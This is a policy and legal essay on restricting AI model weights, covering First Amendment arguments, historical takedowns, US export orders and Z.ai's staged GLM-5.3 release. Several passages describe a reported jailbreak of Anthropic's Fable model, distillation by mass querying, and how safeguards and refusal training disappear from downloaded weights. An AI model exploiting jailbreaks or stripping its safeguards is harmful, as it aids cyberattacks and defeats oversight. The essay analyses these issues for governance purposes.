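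Kerr's padlock example is a strong objection to the Sixth Circuit's wording. It is weaker against the Ninth Circuit's withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, which relied on evidence that cryptographers explained their ideas to one another in code. Nobody explains an idea by writing out billions of model weights. The court also valued source code because colleagues could turn it into a working program and test it. Researchers share weights for a similar reason, but a padlock can also be shared so that others can test it.

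Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. But the court expressed no opinion on object code, so the comparison gives their view little support. They do, however, expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write and discuss those algorithms. If they are right, the government could restrict a model's weights but would find it much harder to suppress a paper explaining how to train one.

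The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, took the other side in early 2024, when the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems. In a comment that other civil-society groups and academics also signed, they cited the source-code cases and warned that controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

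One argument for treating model weights as speech is that they are scientific data. The raw output of a seismograph or DNA sequencer is also unreadable, but a law against publishing it would look like censorship of science. Rozenshtein replies that people mostly use weights to run a model and rarely as a description of anything. That is surely true of most downloads, but it is less convincing when a laboratory publishes a small experimental model so that others can check its findings.

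In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) bases a broader claim on the difference between algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, and weights, which are data. A language model's weights encode a huge collection of human writing, and developers choose what goes into it. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, the Supreme Court described presenting a curated collection of other people's speech as expressive activity. Paradis does not think it matters that people can't read the weights, because they can't read a digital photograph's file either until software decodes it.

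Unlike a decoded photograph, however, which shows a picture somebody took, a model can produce text that nobody chose in advance. Paradis accepts that models transform their data far more than ordinary compression does, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes this decisive. His argument also works better for a model's political outlook than for its skill at hacking. A developer who picks news transcripts to train on may be expressing a view, but it is hard to say what view a browser exploit expresses. A rule aimed at hacking ability would resemble the one Richey upheld in *Karn*.

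Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, makes a separate argument that AI output is speech and that the government should not decide what it may contain. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, treat sharing weights as conduct, but their position is compatible with users having a right to receive the output. That right could matter for Chinese models, whose developers may have no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda for the sake of its recipients.

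Rozenshtein accepts that users' rights set some limit on regulation. He writes that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game, even though the First Amendment does not protect the game's object code as such. But he points out that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights.

On 28 October 2026, Vagle still considered it unclear whether weights are speech (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026). He proposed that any licensing scheme for weights include First Amendment protections regardless.

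### A licence before release

Congress could try to require developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. If Rozenshtein is right, the First Amendment would rarely prevent this. A developer who released a model to protest regulation might have a claim, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. If weights are speech, either as scientific data or as a curated collection of writing, the licence requirement is a prior restraint, and one copied from the 1990s export rules would probably fail.

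Vagle's approach would make the licensing scheme depend less on whether code is speech. To meet the *Freedman* safeguards, Congress could name the dangerous abilities and the tests for them in advance, give officials a fixed number of weeks to decide, and let developers go to court quickly. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think courts would probably allow licensing of this kind even if the First Amendment applies.

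These protections seem worth having even if weights are not speech, since developers would know what they had to show. But a deadline poses a risk that film censors did not face. If it forces officials to approve a model before they discover that it is dangerous, they cannot recall the weights.

Good procedures alone would also not justify every refusal. A court following *Junger* would ask whether withholding the model reduced the harm, which the government would struggle to prove if people could download a similar model from China. A court following *Karn* would leave that question to the president. How closely judges check the government's reasons may therefore matter as much as whether weights count as speech. The users' argument adds little here, because a developer without a release licence could still offer the model as a hosted service.

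### A ban on hosting the files

The government might instead bar websites such as Hugging Face from offering certain weights for download. This is much like banning the sale of a device if weights are merely instructions to a machine, but if they are speech, the level of scrutiny depends on the reason for the ban. A ban based on a model's tested ability to hack would probably face intermediate scrutiny, which the DVD order in *Corley* survived. A ban on Chinese models because they repeat their government's political views would target the message and face strict scrutiny. Americans who wanted to read those views could also object.

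Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to both, because he thinks any law that targets the distribution of language models burdens the expression in them. The scientific-data argument would support at least an exemption for researchers, who often get weights from these sites. Such an exemption would help the government show that it was restricting no more than it needed to. If an official could order a site to remove a file without prompt court review, the site could also object to the order as a prior restraint.

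### A ban on private use

Rozenshtein's argument helps the government least in defending a ban on running models at home. People who do this are not distributing weights. They are using the model to write and to read its output, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people produce this way as their own speech. Whether anyone can read the weights hardly matters, just as it hardly matters whether a novelist can read a word processor's object code. The scientific-data argument would protect a researcher who studies a model privately, but it would do little for someone who wants help with a letter.

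The government could reply that these people can use a hosted model instead. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar reply in *Bernstein*. The majority observed that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations or graphs, but said this would not let the government license economists who use them. This passage would carry limited weight because it was about permission to publish and the opinion is no longer binding. But a hosted model is also a poor option for someone who needs privacy, and the same judges worried about how little privacy people had left online.

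A ban on all private use of a capable model would therefore be the hardest of these rules to defend. A narrower law against making or keeping certain outputs raises different questions, as in the prosecution of Steven Anderegg over AI-generated child abuse images. Laws against breaking into computers largely avoid the speech problem, because they punish the break-in regardless of what software the attacker used.

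## Attempts to recall published files: DVD code, gun blueprints and LLaMA

A licensing rule acts before a file is public. In the cases below, someone with legal power tried to withdraw a file afterwards. Film studios targeted a program that unlocked DVDs, the US State Department targeted plans for a printable pistol, and Meta targeted the leaked weights of its first LLaMA model. Even while copies remain easy to find, a legal order can keep a file out of the products most people use, or stop and punish particular people who passed it on, though people tend to judge such attempts by whether the file disappeared.

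### DeCSS and the film studios

When studios began selling films on DVD in 1997, they scrambled the discs with an encryption system called CSS. Only players with a licensed key could unscramble them, and manufacturers had to keep the keys secret. At first no licensed player ran on Linux, a free operating system. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart the software of a licensed Windows player and extracted its key. Their program, DeCSS, appeared online on 6 October. It copied a film to a hard drive without the encryption, and the user could then compress the copy and send it to anyone.

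The film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters to websites and hosting companies in November, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, had found the program or links to it on at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries. About 93 of those pages were still up. The association sued in California, which outraged many programmers. Some handed out diskettes at the courthouse and made T-shirts with parts of the code on the back. Others ran contests for new ways to spread it.

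The studios sued separately in New York. Their main target was Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers and had posted DeCSS with an article about it. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that bans offering the public a tool designed mainly to get around copy protection. In January 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take the program down. Corley obeyed, but he kept linking to copies on other sites, known as mirrors, and urged readers to create more. That August Kaplan banned the links too.

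The Second Circuit, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), upheld both bans. The judges agreed with *Junger* that code can be speech, but the studios objected only to what DeCSS made a computer do, which the judges did not count as speech. They compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them. Unlike a recipe, which has no effect until a cook reads it and acts, a program may need only a click. The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. They accepted that the government could punish piracy directly instead, but said a rule of this kind need not be the least restrictive one available.

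Corley also argued that an order was pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. This troubled Kaplan, but he thought accepting the argument would reward defendants for persuading other people to post the file. He reasoned that someone about to burn a pasture can't defend himself by pointing to a wildfire heading toward it.

The same argument succeeded in California, where the DVD association claimed that DeCSS contained its trade secrets. A trial judge ordered Andrew Bunner, a Linux user, and other defendants to stop posting it. The Supreme Court of California, in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), held that the order did not violate free speech as long as trade secret law justified it. The California Court of Appeal, in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), then found that trade secret law did not justify the order. Nobody had shown when Bunner posted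 the program, and by early November 1999 news sites were telling readers they could download it free, so the association had no secret left to protect. The judges added that a brief or obscure posting might not destroy a secret, and that whoever originally took the secret could still owe damages.

The two outcomes are compatible because trade secret law protects secrecy, which was already gone. The DMCA bans offering the tool, so it still applied to Corley even if many other people were offering it too. A developer whose weights leaked would therefore have to act very quickly under trade secret law, but a statute against distributing the weights would still apply later to anyone a court could reach.

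### The Liberator pistol

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by law student Cody Wilson, published the design files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Three days later the State Department told Wilson to remove those files and the files for nine other gun components. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, a law journal article, the department relied on the munitions export rules, which treated the files as technical data about weapons. The same rules had once covered PGP.

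People had downloaded the Liberator gun files more than 100,000 times by the time the State Department ordered them taken down. Wilson took them off his site but said that removing them from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard", Motherboard reported in *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down*. The ABA Journal reported that copies were already on foreign websites.

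The company had to keep the files offline until officials decided whether the export rules covered them. According to the legal website Lawfare, officials ruled that six of the original files were covered, along with several new ones the company had submitted. The company sued in 2015, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules while the case went on. *Have gun, will enjoin* (2016), a post on the law blog 600 Camp, quotes the judges as saying that anything posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever".

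That was already true of the Liberator, whose files were still widely available that week, according to The Washington Times (2016). The ruling mattered more for designs the company had not yet published. For those, the State Department was enforcing something close to a requirement to get a licence before release, and the company did not post them on its site.

In June 2018 the State Department settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to let it publish its gun files. The company put them back online in late July, but within days a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement at the request of a group of states. He struck it down in 2019 because the department had not properly explained why it changed its position. The government then moved control of such files to the Commerce Department's export rules. Those rules generally exclude published information, but posting a gun file on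 the open internet in a form ready for a printer can still require a licence.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing its printable gun files for people in the state. The company took the files off its site and mailed them to customers on USB drives for a few months. That November the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone in New Jersey who was not a licensed manufacturer. Since 2020 the company has offered downloads again, but it screens visitors and turns away people outside the United States and those in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

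The company's challenge to the New Jersey law failed in the Third Circuit, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges held on 12 February that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the person invoking the amendment shows that the restricted use communicates something. They rejected the comparison with a musical score from *Junger* because code, unlike a score, often has a purely functional use. They said a court should ask what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it expresses. Defense Distributed had listed its file types without explaining any of this and declined a chance to add the details, so the judges dismissed the case without deciding whether gun files are speech.

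In April the judges refused to rehear the case, as Knapp reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026). In August Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take it. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*, because the Third Circuit considers what code does before deciding whether it is speech. The company also says that its files don't run by themselves. It says they store information, much like blueprints, and that a person needs other software, a printer and some judgment to make a gun from them.

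The Third Circuit's approach could decide a dispute over model weights. In New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, where its rulings bind federal courts, a developer would first have to show what the weights communicate and to whom. For the reasons Rozenshtein gives, that would probably be hard for a company that releases a general-purpose model for people to run.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially, and Meta decided case by case, according to CyberScoop. A week later, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download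 a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice under another part of the DMCA. That part protects a website from copyright claims over its users' uploads if the site removes material when the owner complains. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), the firm named one repository, llama-dl, which helped people download the weights, and also asked GitHub to act against the account holder. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, most of which were other users' copies of the original.

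Under the same law, a user can object by sending a counter-notice. GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner sues, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. The owner of the llama-dl repository objected that copyright did not cover the material. GitHub restored it, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. Meta may have had good reason not to sue, because US copyright protects human authorship and it is unclear whether numbers that a computer calculated during training qualify. A loss would have weakened Meta's claim over every later model.

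Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. They criticised the company for releasing such a powerful model with so little protection against a leak, and asked how it had assessed the risk of misuse. The letter had no legal force. On 18 July, Meta published the weights of a more capable successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Its licence allowed commercial use, except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

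The leak may have made it easier for Meta to choose open release, since restricting access had already failed once, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want developers building on its models. As a private company, Meta decided for itself whether to restrict LLaMA and could reverse that decision without anyone's approval.

### What the takedowns achieved

| | DeCSS | Liberator | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
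| Time from first posting to takedown demand | 29 days | 3 days | 17 days (GitHub notice) |
| Did copies disappear? | No | No | No |
| Did it stay out of mainstream products? | Largely, in the United States | Little market to begin with | Largely, until Llama 2 |
| Did named distributors stop? | Corley did; Bunner won | The company did, then returned with screening | Only briefly |

Faster action would probably not have stopped any of these files from spreading. Microsoft withdrew its language model WizardLM 2 in April 2024, a few hours after publishing it, because its researchers had skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already copied the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft had released it under a licence that let anyone pass it on, so the company had little legal basis for demanding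 that people delete their copies.

The law had more effect on commercial products, because American companies selling DVD-copying software had offices, bank accounts and customers to lose. In 2004 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its popular DVD-copying program, and the company closed within months. In 2009 Judge Patel, who had ruled for Bernstein over encryption, blocked a similar product from RealNetworks. Both judges applied the DMCA ban that the studios had used against Corley. Free software from abroad was harder to stop. VLC, a media player developed mainly in France, plays encrypted DVDs with its own decryption code, and Americans can download it easily.

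LLaMA's non-commercial licence probably did more than the takedown notices to limit use of the leaked model. In April 2023 the company Together and several research groups started RedPajama, a project to reproduce LLaMA in a form that businesses could use. They would have had much less reason to do so if businesses had been willing to build on the leaked copy. Hobbyists were less cautious, and within about a week of the leak the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop.

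Orders worked against people who were known, lived within reach of the court and had something to lose. Corley and Wilson both took their files down when told to. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen over DeCSS, but the courts acquitted him twice in 2003. Whoever leaked LLaMA posted it anonymously, and nobody is known to have been penalized for the leak.

A takedown can therefore still be worthwhile if the main worry is careless use on a large scale. It does much less to stop someone who wants to attack a hospital, because he has no product to sell and won't mind using a site that ignores American courts.

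## US export orders on AI models in 2025 and 2026

The US Commerce Department has twice applied export law to AI models, both times to models with private weights. In January 2025 it created a licence requirement for sending the most advanced weights abroad, then dropped it before any company had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two hosted models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. There is no comparable way to switch off an open-weight model.

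### Control number 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Much of the rule limited exports of AI chips. The rule also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List.

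The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as multiplications). About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need roughly three months to do that many. Fine-tuning counted toward the total. BIS did not believe that any existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced models to reach it soon, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

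This kind of threshold is easy to apply because developers know how much computing they have paid for and nobody has to test the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer can use distillation to give a small model much of a larger one's ability with far fewer operations.

BIS left three groups of weights out of the entry:

- Published weights, whatever their size.
- Closed weights that a developer made by further training a published model, if the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
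- Closed weights trained with fewer operations than the largest published model.

The last exclusion would have raised the threshold whenever someone published a larger model. If a Chinese company had released weights trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported closed weights up to that size without a licence. President Clinton's 1996 order had ruled out this kind of automatic relaxation for encryption.

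A company needed a licence to send weights covered by the entry to any country. The main exception was for companies headquartered in 18 partner countries, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would normally refuse a licence for anyone else, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains.

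BIS also claimed authority over weights that no American had trained. US export law already covered some foreign goods made with American technology, and BIS extended this to models. If a data centre abroad used advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the EAR also covered the large closed models trained there, including fine-tuned and quantised versions. A French company that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company.

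Foreigners could still use these models over the internet. In its conditions for approved data centres abroad, BIS wrote that giving customers access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a hosted model, was "not prohibited". BIS was worried about the weights themselves, and the same conditions set tighter limits on any connection fast enough for someone to extract them within six months.

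### Why BIS exempted published weights

BIS justified the rule by citing US intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could aid powerful cyberattacks, military operations, and mass surveillance. An open-weight model with the same abilities would pose at least the same risks. But BIS judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

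The exemption had little practical effect at the time. King & Spalding knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the most advanced models had historically been closed. The Decoder reported that in 2024 another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had advised the government to gather evidence on open weights and restrict them later if necessary. An article in Just Security also points to a political reason, the backlash against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Many open-source developers opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

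A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one business in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. *The Open-Weight Paradox* correctly criticises the rule for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The control had the narrower purpose of stopping foreign rivals from obtaining weights that American companies wanted to keep secret, which gave those companies their own reasons to cooperate.

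On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the agency promised a replacement. The weights control therefore never blocked an export, and there is no practical evidence of how well it would have worked.

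### The order to Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of users, then publicly released Fable, a version with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The restriction applied both in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

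The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had told the company of a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic described it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

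*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control only after the company refused.

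The government published no evidence that would settle this. It had a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. It also reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. These facts make the order look at least partly personal. But Anthropic had reason to play down the jailbreak, and even a narrow jailbreak can matter if it helps with a dangerous task.

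Fable was one of the most closely monitored models in public use when the government shut it down. Anthropic had never claimed that its safeguards were perfect. Testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break them without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, but the company expected that somebody eventually would. It therefore kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

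### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send these letters confidentially and without asking for public comment. It had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Commerce cited two provisions. The first was section 744.22 of the EAR, which restricts exports that would help military intelligence services in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce did not explain how Fable or Mythos would help those services, or why the order also covered people from every other country. The second was a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind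 the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even if both provisions applied, Commerce still needed an export to control. Rozenshtein says the government might have been trying to control the weights, the model's answers, or any use of the model.

The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the provider's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

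The models' answers fit the EAR less naturally. Its definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer explaining how to build one might count. The Harvard essay objects that Commerce named the two models without specifying any kind of answer, and that it was trying to control answers the models had not yet given.

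A ban on all use, which is how Anthropic understood the order, is the hardest to justify. Under the EAR, the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. BIS wrote in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not one. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

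Commerce could reply that a rival can distil a hosted model by sending it huge numbers of questions. Anthropic had warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories were doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code, which is also possible, and points out that the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. The comparison may understate the risk, since distillation is a practical way to build a competing product. But the risk comes from customers who send questions on that scale, so it does not explain why a foreigner with an ordinary request, such as a Canadian tourist who wanted help with a letter, could not use Fable.

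The government's actions also suggest that existing law did not clearly cover hosted access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that House members thought they needed a new law. The 4E091 entry might have strengthened Commerce's case by putting model weights on the control list, but the administration had rescinded it, and BIS had not meant it to restrict hosted access.

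The company Legion Legaltech sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It challenged the idea that letting someone use a model releases the technology. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which a separate law on economic sanctions stops the president from restricting. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which removed much of the reason for a quick ruling.

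### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos, but not yet Fable, for a selected group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the reported jailbreak. Fable became available again worldwide the next day.

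Anthropic also promised to give the government its most advanced models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. The order therefore got the government these commitments as well as a temporary shutdown. It also affected OpenAI, as officials asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

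One explanation for the reversal, from Cody (2026) in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, is that the order was hard to sustain while rivals offered comparable abilities. This was probably true of the flaws in the demonstration, which other models could also find, but it was less true of Fable's hacking abilities as a whole, at least among open-weight models. The new safeguards and the cost of keeping a leading American product off the market seem at least as likely to have changed officials' minds.

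### The effect on open-weight models

On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. According to an article in Lawfare, the company advertised access without borders and told businesses they could run the model on their own hardware. On 14 June, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

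Commerce could have sent Z.ai a letter too, but it would have achieved little, because Z.ai is a Chinese company and taking the files down would not have recalled copies already downloaded. In July, House lawmakers proposed more powers of the same kind. Their bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026), but a developer can obey such an order only if it still runs the model.

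This gives customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can monitor. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the shutdown helped Chinese open-weight developers and made American models look unreliable. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told businesses to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI. A German company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers does not have to worry about such checks.

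It is much less clear how many customers moved. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order can explain at most the timing of its release and the advertising. Rio's model must also have been in preparation already. Companies had other reasons to choose open-weight models, particularly price. Still, if an order like this pushes users toward self-hosted models, it makes misuse harder to detect, even when the original concern was justified.

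### Where export controls can still act

Export controls have generally worked much better on physical goods than on software and data, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if applied at the right chokepoints, and only there.

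A chokepoint is a stage that producers cannot easily avoid and that a government can reach. Published weights no longer have one, but earlier stages in a model's life are better candidates. A developer needs chips to train a large model, and chipmakers need specialised equipment that few companies sell. According to another article in Just Security, controls on this equipment still impose real costs and delays, but export controls probably cannot determine which country leads in AI. Because developers can also rent chips in another country, a US rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in some data centres that serve Chinese companies. While weights are still secret, a government can require the developer to guard them against theft, as BIS tried to do in 2025.

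All of these controls affect only future models. They might lengthen the capability lag, but they do not restrict GLM-5.2, which already exists. They also affect harmless models as much as dangerous ones, because the same chips can be used for both.

### Narrowing the published exclusion

The government could try to bring published weights under the EAR. Commerce could probably change the published exclusion without a new law, because the exclusion is part of its own regulations. Those regulations have already made exceptions to the exclusion for encryption software and some printable gun files. Congress could instead pass a law making the change. A law would be harder for the next administration to reverse, and it could also settle whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

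The effect of such a change would depend on who published the weights and where:

- An American developer such as Meta would need a licence to post covered weights on an open website, because foreigners could download them. It could try to limit downloads to Americans, as companies did with encryption in the 1990s, but one person could then send the file abroad.
- A website based in the United States might need a licence even for a Chinese model, because the EAR cover foreign items that someone exports from the country. The developer could move the download to a foreign site.
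- A Chinese developer could fall under the rules if it trained the model on American chips and BIS revived its 2025 claim over such weights. The United States could penalise the company, though it could not recover the files. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips would fall outside that claim.
- An American who downloaded a Chinese model from a Chinese website for personal use would not be exporting anything. Export law was never designed to keep foreign software out.

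The change would therefore affect American developers most, and they could already be fined or prosecuted at home. It would be most useful if one of them were about to publish a model clearly more dangerous than any existing open-weight model. If a Chinese model of similar ability were already available, the change would mainly lead more people to use that one.

The Just Security article on open models calls export controls on them "porous and ineffective". It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release, instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries. This approach has the advantage of treating an American criminal with a downloaded model as seriously as a foreign one. It still requires someone with the authority to delay a release, and so far only the developer's own government has had much authority to do so.

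A licence requirement for publishing weights would also have to survive the First Amendment challenges that encryption controls faced. An "is informed" letter would be a particularly weak way to impose one, since BIS can send it in secret and without published tests for what counts as dangerous. In Anthropic's case, a mistaken order deprived customers of access for a few weeks at most, and Commerce could correct it by lifting the control, but no one could undo a mistaken decision to let a developer publish weights. This is the best argument for deciding the rules before the next such model is ready.

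## The release of GLM-5.3 and the duty to test before publishing

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The first government assessment appeared on 17 September, when it was too late to withdraw the model.

### Two weeks with selected partners

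GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai improved it through further training. In the model card released with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had intended some of this improvement, though. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

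By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find a software flaw and confirm that it is real, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a third test, with 869 attack-building tasks and a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247. The difference between finding and exploiting matters because defenders can often fix a flaw as soon as it is found, while an attacker still has to build a working attack.

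During the delay, Z.ai let only selected security partners use the model, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos in its Project Glasswing. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights.

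In a staged release like this one, the developer can reverse every step except the last. A delay is useful if defenders fix flaws in the meantime, or if the developer is willing to change its plans based on what it learns. Z.ai announced an approximate release date along with the delay, which suggests that it expected to adjust the safeguards and then publish regardless of what it learned.

Z.ai announced four protections. The table shows what happens to each once someone downloads the weights.

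| Protection | On Z.ai's own service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | Z.ai can block a request | Absent unless the user adds a filter |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Z.ai can spot misuse and ban the user | Z.ai sees nothing |
| Identity checks for the most sensitive hacking functions | Z.ai can turn people away | Absent |
| Training to reject malicious tasks | Present | Present until the user removes it |

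Z.ai could have preserved some of the identity checks' value by leaving the sensitive abilities out of the public weights, but it apparently did not. The model card for those weights lists the same hacking scores as the August announcement, and outside testers later got similar results. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model after publication.

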